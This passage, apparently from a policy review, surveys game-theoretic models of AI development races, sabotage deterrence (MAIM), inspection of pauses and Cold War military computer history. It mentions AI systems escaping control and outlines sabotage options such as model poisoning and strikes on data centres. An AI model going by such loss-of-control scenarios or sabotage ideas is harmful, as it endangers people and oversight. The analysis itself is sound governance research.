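| **Player works unsafely** | 1.5 | 0.75 |

This is a Prisoner's Dilemma, in which both players end up with 0.75 instead of 1.

In simulations by Han and colleagues, players in a population of 100 tend to copy whoever is doing better, and sometimes try something new, rather than working out the best choice. Unsafe work then spreads whenever the risk p is below 1 − 1/(3s), although everyone would be better off with safe work once p is above 1 − 1/s. At s = 1.5, this dilemma exists when the risk is between 33 and 78 per cent. From 67 per cent upwards the game is a Stag Hunt, but unsafe work still spreads up to 78 per cent because a safe player loses so much when it meets an unsafe one.

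The upper limit rises with the number of players, to about 88 per cent for three, 92 per cent for four and 94 per cent for five, because a larger group is more likely to contain at least one player who cuts corners and wins. In the basic model, the setback affects only the player who took the risk. Extending it to the safe rival changes almost nothing in a short race, because that rival would have lost anyway.

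In a long race, where the prize is so distant that players care mainly about the earnings from each step, the speed advantage stops mattering and safe work usually spreads. The outcome then depends on how dangerous unsafe work is and how likely others are to discover it and refuse the product. Han and colleagues also found cases where players are too careful and more risk-taking would benefit everyone. The contest over targeting software looks more like a long race, because an army benefits from every version that works. But secrecy makes discovery less likely, and an army's own commanders may be the only people able to refuse a faulty product.

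Players in this model all meet one another on equal terms. Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings*, placed the same game on networks in which a few players have many connections and most have few. Unsafe work became much less common. Arranging players on a regular grid, where everyone has the same number of neighbours, made hardly any difference, so the improvement came from the unequal number of connections. The network version may help explain how habits spread among hundreds of companies, but four powers that all watch one another are closer to the original model.

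### Deploying first at a loss

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that the risk of a shared disaster, even a very large one, need not persuade states to wait before deploying general AI. The model, which first circulated in December 2025, has two states that can each deploy such a system. Deployment costs I, and the system is safe with probability π. If it is safe, almost all of its value V goes to whichever state deployed first. If it is unsafe, both states lose R.

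Taking the case where the second state gets none of the prize, the payoffs are:

- first to deploy: πV − (1 − π)R − I
- second: −(1 − π)R

The expected loss from disaster, (1 − π)R, appears in both lines, so it cancels when a state compares being first with being second. Going first is better than going second whenever V exceeds I/π, however large R is. Deployment is worth the risk only when V exceeds (I + (1 − π)R)/π. Tan calls the range between these two values the "suicide region".

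If I is 10, π is 0.5 and R is 100, the suicide region runs from 20 to 120. At a value of 60, the first state can expect to lose 30 and the second to lose 50, so each would rather be first. If R rises to 1,000, the region runs from 20 to 1,020. A worse disaster makes the region larger and does not deter anyone. Tan contrasts this with a nuclear standoff, where a state that holds back survives if the other also holds back, so a more destructive war gives both a stronger reason to wait.

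A state has more reason to deploy first if it believes its own system is safer than its rival's. Suppose it thinks its system has a 60 per cent chance of being safe and its rival's only 40 per cent. With R at 100, deploying first reduces the expected loss from disaster by 20, which is more than the cost of 10, so the state would go first even if the prize were worth nothing. Tan concludes that a limited accident would probably not slow the race, and could speed it up if each side trusted its own precautions more than the other's.

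The argument depends on what happens if a state waits. Tan compares being first only with being second, so at least one state always deploys. If neither state deployed in the example above, both would get 0, which is better than losing 30 or 50. A state that trusted its rival to wait would therefore wait too, as in a Stag Hunt. Tan answers that the race is already under way, so each state should expect the other to go ahead. Some officials may think this way, but the answer assumes the distrust that a model of racing should explain.

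Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion about large risks. They modelled two firms that can speed up, slow down or pause at any moment while safety research advances at a steady rate. The danger grows as the more advanced firm gets further ahead of that research, and a disaster ends both firms' profits. They compare two strategies, racing and restraint. Only racing is stable when the danger is low, and both are stable when it is intermediate. When the danger is high, only restraint is stable, and the leader pauses until safety research or its rival catches up.

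The results differ because a leader in Fudenberg and Koh's model can reduce the danger by pausing, whereas in Tan's model the danger is the same whether a state goes first or second. Tan's model suits a single deployment that nobody can undo, but an army can withdraw, repair and redeploy most military software, such as a targeting program. A faulty drone rarely ruins both sides, and a good one does not give its owner lasting control over the other side, so the model fits autonomous weapons less well than Tan suggests. Fudenberg and Koh wrote about profit-making firms but think their results might also apply to competition between the United States and China.

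They also found that restraint is harder to sustain when firms can hide new capabilities for a time, because a firm that cheats can build a longer lead before its rival responds. This finding conflicts with the warning in *Racing to the Precipice* about too much information. In that paper's model, teams choose their level of safety once, and the leader learns only how close the challenger is. In a continuing race, each side can also use what it learns to react if the other speeds up. Tan expects good monitoring to calm the early stages of a race but to cause a final sprint if a lagging state sees that its rival is about to deploy.

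### Three companies and a common rule

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, tried to measure how much faster competitors go than they would under a rule that bound them all. In the model, three AI companies race from an AI that can automate machine-learning engineering to one that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each company chooses how much of its computing power to spend on making its models more capable, while 5 per cent always goes to safety research. Knowledge about safety accumulates over time, so a slower company is better prepared when it reaches the dangerous stages. A catastrophe at any company destroys what all three have at stake.

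| | Computing power spent on capability | Length of the race | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three companies racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| No prize for arriving early | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Prize remains, but each company counts all the hazard it adds | 3.1% | about 37 months | 33% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

Companies race for two reasons. The first is to win commercial leadership. When three companies are level, each has a one in three chance of winning it, and a year's head start over the other two raises a company's chance to 55 per cent. The industry as a whole gains nothing from this competition, because one company wins leadership however fast they all go. The second reason is that a company adding to the danger considers only what it would lose itself, not what its two rivals would lose.

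Gan compares these forces by asking how much an extra month of delay must reduce the hazard before a company will accept it. Under the common rule, a reduction of 0.25 per cent is enough. A company that ignores its rivals' losses requires 0.75 per cent, and one that also wants the prize requires 8.3 per cent.

It is harder to say how much of the extra catastrophe risk comes from each force, because the two strengthen each other and the answer depends on which is removed first. Removing the prize first eliminates 63 of the 69 percentage points that separate racing from the common rule, or 91 per cent of the gap. If companies first count all the hazard they add, the prize accounts for only 39 per cent. The average of the two is 65 per cent. When Gan sets the risk at full speed to 25 per cent instead of 75, the average falls to 44 per cent and the uncounted hazard becomes the larger cause.

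The numbers describe a scenario and are not estimates. Gan took the 18 months and the 75 per cent from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and assumed that racing companies spend half their computing power on capability. Gan then set the strength of the prize so that companies would choose to spend half. The racing row of the table is therefore an input, and the other rows are results. If the race at full speed lasts less than about 13 months, or its risk is below about 12 per cent, companies won't choose to spend half, however strong the prize.

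The common rule is also more drastic than its 69-month timeline suggests, because companies almost stop research on capability. They still finish in that time because the model assumes their computing power doubles every six months, growing nearly 2,900-fold over the period. The rule is the one that best serves the companies' own interests, and it leaves out losses to everyone else.

Safety measures that do not limit speed achieve less. If all three companies devote 25 per cent of their computing power to safety instead of 5, they also raise capability research to 75 per cent, and the risk falls only from 75 to 54 per cent. With the same share for safety under a common rule, the risk would be 4.1 per cent. Gan therefore expects that the White House accord of September 2026, which provides for safety audits but no speed limit, will not slow the race. If one company alone slows to the pace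 of the common rule, its rivals cut capability research only from 50 to 35 per cent, and the risk is still 57 per cent.

Adding competitors also shortens the race and raises the risk. Two companies take about 28 months and face a 53 per cent risk, while four take under 15 months and face 81 per cent. The calculation holds the industry's total hazard constant at any given pace, so the added risk comes from stronger incentives to hurry, not from having more laboratories where something could go wrong.

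Both incentives exist between states, though their sizes may be very different. A government competes for security or dominance, which it may value more than a company values market leadership. It ignores the harm to other countries, but it would lose its own population in a catastrophe, so it may count more of the danger than a company that considers only its own stake. Governments could impose a common rule on companies, while states would have to agree on one and check compliance themselves. Gan's months and percentages should not be applied to an arms race, but the finding that safety spending alone can lead competitors to speed up is relevant. *Safety Not Guaranteed* finds a similar effect between states, which may respond to a safer technology by using it more recklessly.

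### What the results depend on

In these models, a race is dangerous mainly because coming first is worth much more than coming second. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, one team wins everything, and Tan shows that the suicide region disappears if the two states share the prize equally. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) lets the size of the winner's advantage vary in a model of two countries, and argues that self-interest could lead them to stop. Command software probably will not produce a single winner, though general AI might.

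The models also assume that safety work takes time or resources that could have gone into moving faster. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives this some support for companies, noting that developers who delay a release for more testing risk losing customers to less cautious competitors. In an army, safety and speed conflict less, because a system that fails in bad weather or under jamming is both unsafe and useless. They conflict more over precautions that protect other people, such as a second check for civilians or a pause before retaliation, because a weapon can work without them.

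The last assumption is that a disaster harms every competitor, including those that were careful. This is why the expected disaster drops out of the comparison in Tan's model, and why the firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model share a reason to hold back. The assumption fits an AI that escapes control or a false missile warning that starts a nuclear war. It fits less well when a targeting system misidentifies a building, because the harm falls on the people inside and the government that fielded the system may lose very little. The competitors then have no shared danger to restrain them, and neither side's payoffs include the victims' losses.

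## Models of restraint, sabotage and verified agreement

A power that cares only about itself may still hold back if racing endangers it too. This is most plausible for superintelligence, so the models of restraint deal mainly with superintelligence or general AI.

### Whether a race to superintelligence defeats itself

Katzke and Futerman start from two premises that the case for racing depends on, that the first state to build superintelligence gains a decisive military advantage and that governments know it. Such an advantage has to include a way to prevent nuclear retaliation, since otherwise a nuclear power could still deter the leading state. Russia or China would then see a nearly finished American project as a threat to its survival. Either might judge a limited attack on data centres or chip factories less dangerous than waiting. Katzke and Futerman take no position on how likely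 an AI is to escape control.

The United States could escape this danger in three ways, but each weakens the case for racing. Its rivals might not grasp what superintelligence means, in which case they are not racing either. The United States might keep the project secret, but electricity use, supply chains and the movements of researchers would probably reveal it. Or China might hold back because it expected to win, which requires a race so close that nobody has time for safety. The case for racing also assumes conditions that make loss of control more likely. Rivals could match or interrupt gradual progress, so a decisive advantage requires a sudden leap, which leaves the least time to work out how to control the result.

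A government could accept all of this and still want to race, if it valued the prize more than it feared the danger. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, gives two countries payoffs of that kind. Survival is worth 1 to each, and sole control of the technology is worth another 4. The risk of catastrophe is 10 per cent if both pause, 20 per cent if one races and 40 per cent if both do. After development costs, each country's payoffs are:

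| | Rival pauses | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Country pauses** | 2.5 | 0.6 |
| **Country races** | 3.2 | 1.0 |

This is a Prisoner's Dilemma, whereas Katzke and Futerman describe a Stag Hunt. If racing alone carried a risk above 34 per cent instead of 20, and the other inputs stayed the same, a country would no longer gain by racing against a rival that had paused, and the game would become a Stag Hunt. Which game describes superintelligence therefore depends largely on how dangerous a government believes racing alone to be, including the danger of being attacked, and on how much it wants control. Gan concedes that there is no evidence for the values given to survival and control.

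In his RAND essay *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr rejects the premise that superintelligence would give the leader a decisive advantage. He expects it to emerge through many small steps and unevenly across fields, so that no single moment offers total dominance. If he is right, rivals have less reason to attack and the leader has less reason to race.

### Deterrence by sabotage

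In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) propose using the threat of sabotage as a restraint. Under "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", or MAIM, any state that makes a bid for AI dominance can expect its rivals to wreck the project. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) describes possible measures of increasing severity, from cyberattacks and the poisoning of models to the destruction of data centres. The name recalls the Cold War's mutual assured destruction, but under MAIM rivals threaten to disable a project before it is finished, whereas nuclear deterrence relies on the threat of punishment after an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, compare MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme.

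Each side must first be able to see what the other is doing. Hendrycks and Khoja most want to deter an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems design their successors without human help. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that states would find such progress harder to observe than the proposal assumes, and Mazarr sees no obvious threshold at which to strike. Another critic, David Abecassis, fears that a recursion could finish within days or weeks. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections allow months or years, and that inspections could support an earlier red line. But companies hand research over to AI gradually, so two governments could look at the same laboratory and disagree about whether it had crossed the red line.

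Each side must also be able to strike targets that matter. Hendrycks and Khoja point out that the largest data centres are too big and too hot to bury easily, that security at most laboratories is lax, and that a powerful state could block the supply of advanced chips for months or years. Mazarr objects that neither the United States nor China could strike hundreds of AI sites in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. These arguments concern different tasks, since spoiling one training run takes far less than destroying a country's ability to start another. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* identifies a key assumption of such schemes, that a successful strike would keep smarter-than-human systems from being built.

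Finally, a state must believe that it would be worse off racing and being sabotaged than holding back. Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND doubt this, because a state that halts its own programme loses about as much as one whose programme is wrecked. Under Gan's payoffs, the chance of sabotage needed to deter a country from racing alone depends on what follows the sabotage. If an open race follows, worth 1.0 to the victim, a 32 per cent chance is enough. If the victim returns to a mutual pause, the chance must be 54 per cent when 0.6 of development costs are wasted, and 100 per cent when nothing is wasted. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the threat is useful even against a determined rival, which would have to spend money on protection and would reveal its intentions by doing so.

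Critics worry most about escalation. Mazarr foresees each side watching the other with near-paranoid intensity, ready to start a war over ambiguous signs. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) adds that nobody knows where states' red lines on AI lie, so a minor incident could turn into a major war without passing through the usual stages. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that these dangers come from the race itself. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) agree that racing also raises the risk of escalation, but they still count that risk as a real drawback of deterrence. They also expect better hardware and algorithms to make any deterrence regime temporary. Hendrycks and Khoja explain why states would be afraid even without a doctrine of sabotage, but such a doctrine also gives states attack plans that they may carry out by mistake.

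In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Oscar Delaney object that victims may not know who attacked them. Hendrycks and Khoja consider this harmless because the prospect of failure discourages a project regardless of who causes it. That answers the objection about deterrence, but peace is still at risk because a government that cannot identify the saboteur may retaliate against the wrong country or mistake an accident for an attack.

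Russia could threaten to sabotage its rivals' AI projects more easily than it could build competing ones, because a nuclear power does not need a frontier model to damage a data centre. But Russia has little frontier AI for others to sabotage in return, so the threat would hardly be mutual. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest that a state in this position might prefer outright preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals' projects or stealing their models.

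They do not discuss the European Union, so its position has to be inferred. France or another member would have to carry out any attack, because the Union has no army. Europe's best source of leverage is the Dutch company ASML, the only maker of the lithography machines that print the most advanced chips. Withholding these machines would slow future chip production but would not stop a project running on chips already installed. Withholding them from the United States would also mean coercing the ally that most members rely on for defence.

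### When a moratorium serves both sides

Governments can show restraint without being threatened if each fears loss of control enough. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* calculates how strong that fear must be for two states that each choose to race or to pause. The winner has a 15 per cent chance of losing control of its system if it raced and no chance if it paused. A safe win is worth 1, and a rival's safe win is worth 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage. If either state loses control, both lose C. The paper describes a last variable, σ, as uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible, but in its formulas one state always wins and σ only makes the winner harder to predict.

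With B = 0.15/σ, a state that is level with its rival joins a pause when

C > W(1 − e^(−B))/0.3 − 1,

and pauses even if the rival races when

C > 0.85W(e^B − 1)/0.3 − 1.

The paper's main case has a winner who takes everything and little uncertainty. These thresholds follow from the formulas for that case and for two variants:

| Two equal states | Pause if the rival pauses | Pause even if the rival races |
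|---|---|---|
| W = 1, σ = 0.1 | C above 1.6 | C above 8.9 |
| Smaller winner's advantage (W = 0.7, σ = 0.1) | C above 0.8 | C above 5.9 |
| More uncertainty (W = 1, σ = 0.2) | C above 0.8 | C above 2.2 |

In the main case, both states race if they think losing control is less than 1.6 times as bad as a safe win is good. If they put this ratio between 1.6 and 8.9, they are in a Stag Hunt, where each prefers to stop only if the other does. Above 8.9, each stops whatever the other does. A government that expected loss of control to destroy its country would presumably put the ratio well above 9, so if it raced anyway, it probably did not believe the 15 per cent figure.

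Inequality between the states makes a joint pause harder. If one state's lead gives it a 73 per cent chance of winning when both make the same choice, it would join a pause at any C above 0.4. The follower would join only above 2.8, because it is unlikely to win without taking risks.

In the model, a moratorium means building superintelligence slowly and safely, because a state that pauses can still win. A permanent ban would deny both states the prize, which would change the thresholds. The paper also argues that the perceived harm from losing control is rising, citing opinion polls, statements by researchers and new government safety institutes. These are signs of concern, but they don't show what a government would give up. One of the paper's examples is President Biden's 2023 order on AI safety, which President Trump revoked in January 2025.

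Fudenberg and Koh also give formulas for the two levels of hazard at which their firms' behaviour changes. A firm's profit grows at rate α as its own capability rises and shrinks at rate β as its rival's capability rises. A firm doing safety research advances at a fraction g of full speed. Below the lower limit, (1 − g)(α − β), only racing is stable. This limit equals the profit growth each firm loses when both slow down. Above the upper limit, (1 − g)α, only restraint is stable. This limit equals the profit growth a firm loses by slowing down alone. If α is 2, β is 1 and g is one half, the limits are 0.5 and 1. Secrecy matters most between the limits, where restraint may hold only if each firm discovers the other's progress soon enough. Above the upper limit, restraint can survive however long discovery takes.

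### Why agreements have a clock

Gan asks how long two countries could rely on inspection to enforce a pause. The leader starts six months ahead. If only the leader paused, the follower would need 12 months to catch up, because 81 per cent of the follower's initial progress comes from ideas that spread from the leader, and that source disappears as the gap closes.

If both countries pause, the gap between them stays the same, but their computing power keeps doubling every six months, as it does in Gan's model of three companies. A secret programme started two years into the pause would have 16 times as much computing power as one started on the first day, which in the model makes research four times as fast. The time the programme needs to catch up falls from 12 months at the start of the pause to 8.6 months after one year and 5.7 months after two. The other country has only that long to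 discover the cheating and restart its own work.

Inspectors must be likely enough to find a violation that neither country gains by cheating, and inspection must cost each country no more than it gains from the agreement. With the payoffs given earlier, a 32 per cent chance of finding a violation in time to respond is enough to deter cheating. This requires a discovery rate of 0.383/w a month, where w is the number of months available to respond. Each country gains 1.5 from the agreement before the cost of inspection. Gan assumes that inspection costs 27 per unit of the monthly rate, so each country will accept a rate of at most 0.056. Both conditions can be met only while w is at least 6.9 months, which is true until month 18.9 of the pause.

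| Change to the example | Last month in which the agreement can hold |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Inspection costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Inspection costs twice as much | never |
| Restarting takes two months | 10.9 |
| Computing power doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| Inspectors also verify that both do equal safety research | 25.5 |
| Follower has as much computing power as the leader | never |
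| Countries are equal, and a 12-month lead is decisive | 12.4 |
| Countries are equal, and a six-month lead is decisive | never |

Similar countries have less time to catch each other cheating because a follower that relies on its own research does not slow down as it approaches the leader. With equal computing power, it closes a six-month gap in 4.4 months instead of 12, and deterring it takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring. If the countries are also equal in capability, a country that cheats takes the lead immediately, and the time to respond depends on how large a lead must become before it is decisive. In the moratorium model, however, equal rivals are the most willing to stop.

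These dates are examples, not forecasts. A 32 per cent chance of discovery deters a country that weighs the risk against the gain, but a country that cheats anyway escapes discovery 68 per cent of the time. Gan also treats being overtaken as a strategic defeat, although in the simulation a leader that waited out a 36-month pause would still be first to build an AI that surpasses human experts.

The assumed danger also affects whether an agreement can hold. If a race carries the 80 per cent risk assumed in Gan's full scenario, the leader at first prefers to keep waiting even if it catches the follower cheating. Its threat to restart becomes believable only after about six months of safety research, and the agreement can hold only from month 6.1 to month 10.4. Danger has the opposite effect in Fudenberg and Koh's model because a firm that has pulled ahead can still pause, whereas a country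 that cheats in Gan's game cannot stop.

Inspection may also become more expensive, though Gan holds its price constant. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) considers a regime that limits the computing power used for training and gathers AI chips into monitored data centres. Smugglers could put chips out of inspectors' reach, and new methods could let developers spread training across small sites. The computing power needed for a given capability also falls each year, with estimates ranging from threefold to sixtyfold. Once someone has trained a dangerous model, it may be impossible to prove that every copy is gone. In Gan's model, doubling the price of inspection prevents the agreement from starting at all, so governments that postpone negotiations may lose the option.

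### Acting alone

Without an agreement, one country's safety rules can make the world less safe. In Gan's simulation, the risk of catastrophe is 80 per cent when leader and follower both race. A monthly ceiling on risk lowers the danger from the leader's own programme, counted alone, from 75 to 65 per cent, but raises the global risk to 97 per cent if the follower keeps racing. A rule that researchers may use only models some months old has a similar effect, raising the global risk to 87 per cent. Both rules slow the leader near the end of the race, when systems are most dangerous, so the follower gets close and two highly capable programmes run side by side for longer.

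Rules that slow the leader from the start result in lower global risk. If the leader spends 5 per cent of its computing power on capability research and 25 per cent on safety throughout, the risk falls to 41 per cent. A 12-month pause devoted to safety research lowers it to 29 per cent.

All these figures apply only if the first country to finish ends the danger from the other, perhaps by intervening. If both countries finish their programmes instead, the risk is 99 per cent in an open race or with the ceiling, 97 with the rule on older models and 94 with the pause. The two rules then do no extra harm, but acting alone does little to lower the risk.

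A country can also keep developing AI while trying to convince others that it will not use the technology to destroy them. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) explores how the United States could do this. It could make public promises that would be damaging to break, or take steps that would leave it unable to overpower other states even if it wanted to. Patell and Guest warn that promises binding a country today may not hold once AI has made it far stronger, and that a later president may have different aims.

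Such promises do not have to be perfect. An adversary might see a 50 per cent chance that AI can give anyone a decisive advantage, a 50 per cent chance that, if so, the United States would get it, and a 50 per cent chance that Washington would then use it for conquest. Together, these estimates put the threat at 12.5 per cent. If the promises lowered only the last estimate to 20 per cent, the threat would fall to 5 per cent, which might be enough to avert a preventive war.

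Mazarr proposes that the United States and China promise not to attack each other's AI programmes, and that they back the promise with resilience, including hidden, dispersed and hardened data centres. These measures would make a first strike less tempting, but they would also make sabotage harder to threaten and chips harder for inspectors to count. A government that took them in case an agreement failed could therefore make an agreement harder to reach.

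### Adding a third and a fourth power

The models in this section have two players. The calculations below extend them to four, and are inferences, not results from the papers.

Trust is harder to achieve with several rivals. Under Katzke and Futerman's payoffs, a state needs 11 per cent confidence in a single rival. With three rivals, it needs 48 per cent confidence in each if they decide independently and any one of them can spoil the arrangement.

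*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* predicts that additional players would leave less room for a moratorium, and its formulas support this. For four equal powers in the main case, the cost at which each will join a general pause rises from 1.6 to 2.9, and the cost at which each will stop alone rises from 8.9 to 13.8. If the four form two alliances of two and each power counts its ally's victory as its own, the threshold for joining a pause returns to 1.6. European doubts about Washington would raise it again.

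Having more potential saboteurs makes a bid for dominance more likely to fail, but it also makes mistaken attacks more likely. If each of three rivals had a 5 per cent chance a year of attacking on a false alarm, the chance that at least one would do so in a given year would be about 14 per cent. The victim would have three suspects instead of one, and allies might each hold back from a justified attack because they expected the other to carry it out.

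Inspection among four powers involves six pairs, and the agreement fails if any power runs out of time to respond to another. If each power paid to inspect the other three at Gan's price, its cost would triple, which is more than enough to prevent the agreement. A shared inspectorate would cost less. The United States and China could instead begin without Russia and the EU, which are far enough behind the frontier to give the signatories time. But an outsider would keep advancing during the pause, so the signatories would eventually have to bring it in or end the pause.

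## The historical record of arms races and military computers

Richardson's equation describes how rivals' arms grow, but not whether the growth ends in war. Political scientists have studied this question using records of past disputes. Most of their studies find that arms races and wars tend to occur together, but it is much harder to tell whether the races cause the wars.

### Arms races and war

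Wallace (1979), in *Arms Races and Escalation*, asked whether serious disputes between major powers were more likely to end in war if the two sides had been in an arms race. Wallace estimated how fast each side's military spending was growing before a dispute and multiplied the two rates, so a high score should mean both were arming quickly. Of the 28 disputes that followed an arms race, 23 ended in war, compared with 3 of the 71 others.

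Critics found several faults in Wallace's work. His score multiplied two countries' growth rates, so it could be high even if only one side was racing. Rates of 30 and 4 per cent give almost the same score as two rates of 11. Most of the wars came from the two world wars, which Wallace had divided into pairs of countries, so one war could count many times. One pair was the Soviet Union and Japan in 1945, when the wider war was nearly over. In 1983 the political scientist Paul Diehl recoded the disputes among major powers from 1816 to 1970 and found no clear relationship between arms races and war. About three quarters of the wars in his data had no mutual build-up before them.

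Sample (1997), in *Arms Races and Dispute Escalation*, then tried several measures of arms races on several sets of disputes. The link with war was positive every time, but far weaker than the one Wallace found. Removing the disputed pairs from the world wars made little difference. The rows for Diehl and Sample each show one of several tests.

| Study | Disputes after an arms race that ended in war | Other disputes that ended in war | First rate divided by second |
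|---|---|---|---|
| Wallace | 23 of 28 (82%) | 3 of 71 (4%) | 19 |
| Diehl | 3 of 13 (23%) | 9 of 73 (12%) | 1.9 |
| Sample | 14 of 53 (26%) | 17 of 204 (8%) | 3.2 |

In Sample's test, 14 of the 53 disputes that followed an arms race ended in war. If arms races made no difference, about 6 would have, so the result is unlikely to be chance. Even so, about three quarters of these disputes ended without war, and more than half of all the wars in the data had no arms race before them.

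All these studies start from disputes, so they miss any arms race that deterred a dispute from starting. Gibler, Rider and Hutchison (2005), in *Taking Arms Against a Sea of Troubles*, avoided this problem by first identifying arms races among rival states between 1816 and 1993 and then checking what followed. They found that disputes and wars were both more likely after an arms race, and they found no sign of deterrence.

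Hostility could still explain the pattern, because it leads states both to arm and to fight. Suppose that war follows 30 per cent of 60 disputes between bitter rivals and 5 per cent of 200 disputes between milder rivals. Suppose also that an arms race comes before 45 of the bitter disputes and 8 of the milder ones, but has no effect on whether they end in war. About 26 per cent of the disputes after an arms race would then end in war, compared with about 7 per cent of the others. These figures are close to Sample's. Crescenzi and Diehl (1998), in *Reconfiguring the Arms Race-War Debate*, therefore called for tests of whether the link is direct, indirect or spurious. Gibler and colleagues still found a link when they used a statistical model meant to separate the effect of arming from that of hostility. But such a model can only account for the hostility that researchers measure, and governments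 may also arm because they expect a war. Katzke and Futerman cite this study for the claim that arms races can cause conflict, which goes further than the evidence.

In *Military Spending and War*, Benmelech and Monteiro (2025) studied 161 countries over 75 years and found that higher military spending did not make conflict more likely in the short run. A 12 per cent increase was associated with a 2 per cent lower chance of conflict ten years later. This is a drop of about half a percentage point, because countries were in conflict in 26 per cent of the years studied. Most of these conflicts were civil wars, though, and spending had no significant effect on direct fighting between two states. The result does not contradict Gibler and colleagues, because an increase in one country's budget is not an arms race.

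None of this research recorded whether armies skipped tests or weakened human control to keep up with a rival. Evidence of that has to come from the histories of particular systems.

### SAGE and the cost of hurry

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949, about three years earlier than American intelligence had expected. According to MIT Lincoln Laboratory, which grew out of the American response, the physicist George Valley visited an air-defence radar station and was appalled to find leftover wartime equipment and barely trained operators. Bombers could also fly under the radar beams. Stopping them would take many radars placed close together and a computer fast enough to combine their reports as they arrived. Valley found a suitable computer at MIT, in a project that was about to lose its sponsor.

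The result was SAGE, the Semi-Automatic Ground Environment, the first large control system built around digital computers. Radars sent their data over telephone lines to concrete blockhouses, where a computer showed each aircraft as a track on a screen. Officers decided which tracks were hostile and assigned fighters or missiles to them. The computer then calculated their courses to the targets.

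In January 1954 the National Security Council ordered SAGE installed "with all practicable speed", according to *The Evolution of U.S. Strategic Command and Control and Warning 1945-1972*, a study for the Defense Department by Wainstein, Cremeans and colleagues (1975). They describe a general feeling at the time that money was no object. The first site opened in June 1958. MITRE's *The SAGE Story* puts SAGE's total cost above that of the Manhattan Project, and the Computer History Museum's *How Big Was SAGE?* puts it at more than $10 billion.

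In *Vigilance and Vacuum Tubes* (1998), a public lecture given with the SAGE veterans Les Earnest and Jim Wong, the historian Paul Edwards argued that SAGE probably would not have worked. An enemy could easily have jammed it, and Edwards said that many of its tests had been fudged. Earnest, an engineer, recalled that in his first week he asked a colleague what happened if the enemy jammed the radars, and the colleague replied that they shut down. The Pentagon had also refused to pay to put the centres underground, and the Air Force put many of them on bomber bases, which would have been among the first targets in a war.

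A large exercise in 1961 gives some independent evidence. Defenders intercepted about 25 per cent of the attacking bombers, according to the 142nd Wing's *Remembering Operation Sky Shield II, October 14-15, 1961*. That was well above the 10 per cent Edwards gives for the Battle of Britain, but he also noted that even half a dozen nuclear bombers getting through would be a catastrophe. The exercise tested all of North America's air defences, not SAGE alone. Its results stayed secret until 1997, according to Smithsonian Magazine, so few outsiders could challenge the official confidence in the system. SAGE ran until 1983, but by the time it was fully operational in 1963, the main threat had moved from bombers to missiles, which it could not stop.

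Earnest also described two dangerous faults in the control of Bomarc, a nuclear-capable anti-aircraft missile that SAGE could direct. If operators sent practice commands and then turned a switch from "test" to "operate" without resetting each missile, every missile would rise and fire. Boeing fixed this as soon as reviewers reported it. The other fault was that if both telephone lines to a launch site failed, the equipment turned line noise into random signals, which would produce a firing command in a little over two minutes on average. A launch also required a direction, speed and altitude, so the missile would almost certainly rise and then abort. Earnest recalled that this happened near Washington two weeks after he had reported the danger.

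Both faults could have had terrible consequences, but they are weak evidence that haste caused unsafe operation, since engineers building such a new system might have made the same mistakes with more time. Careful review found both faults, and every deliberate launch required action by two officers. Haste more clearly led the United States to commit billions to a defence before anyone had established that it could survive an attack or cope with jamming.

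A 1958 test of the DEW Line, the chain of Arctic radars that gave early warning to the same defences, revealed the opposite problem to automation bias. The radars detected all 73 test flights, but only 14 per cent of the 9,750 alarms on the main search radars were genuine, as Wainstein and colleagues report. Another type of radar gave as many as four false alarms a minute, and its operators lost confidence in it. A warning system can therefore fail even when it detects every aircraft, because its operators may have learned to ignore it.

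### Perimeter and the decision to retaliate

Soviet leaders worried instead that an American strike might kill them before they could order retaliation. The missiles that the United States began to base in West Germany in 1983 could arrive within minutes. The Soviet answer was Perimeter, a system often called the "dead hand", which entered service in 1985. Most of what is publicly known about it comes from Valery Yarynich, an officer who worked on it, and from the American researcher Bruce Blair and the journalist David Hoffman.

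By their accounts, the high command would switch the system on in a crisis, in effect giving permission in advance. Sensors would then look for the light, shocks and radiation of nuclear explosions on Soviet soil, while other equipment checked whether the links to the General Staff still worked. If there had been explosions and the links had failed, authority would pass to a few officers in a deep bunker. They could launch rockets that would fly across the country and transmit firing orders directly to the surviving nuclear missiles.

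In Perimeter, machines would therefore check the conditions and pass on the order, but people would turn the system on and other people would decide whether to fire. Soviet designers considered a version without the bunker crew, but Yarynich said their superiors rejected it. Outsiders cannot rule out an automatic mode. On this evidence, Perimeter, which Rendall and colleagues use as a precedent for automated launch decisions, is only a partial one.

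Yarynich believed that Perimeter made the world safer, because leaders who were sure of retaliation had less reason to fire on an unconfirmed warning. His argument is serious, but the bunker crew would have had permission to start a nuclear war, little time to decide and nobody to consult. The Soviet Union also kept the system secret, so it could not deter an American attack. A Russian commander said in 2011 that Perimeter was still in service. Several other nuclear powers have since pledged to keep people in control of launch decisions.

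### The Strategic Computing Initiative

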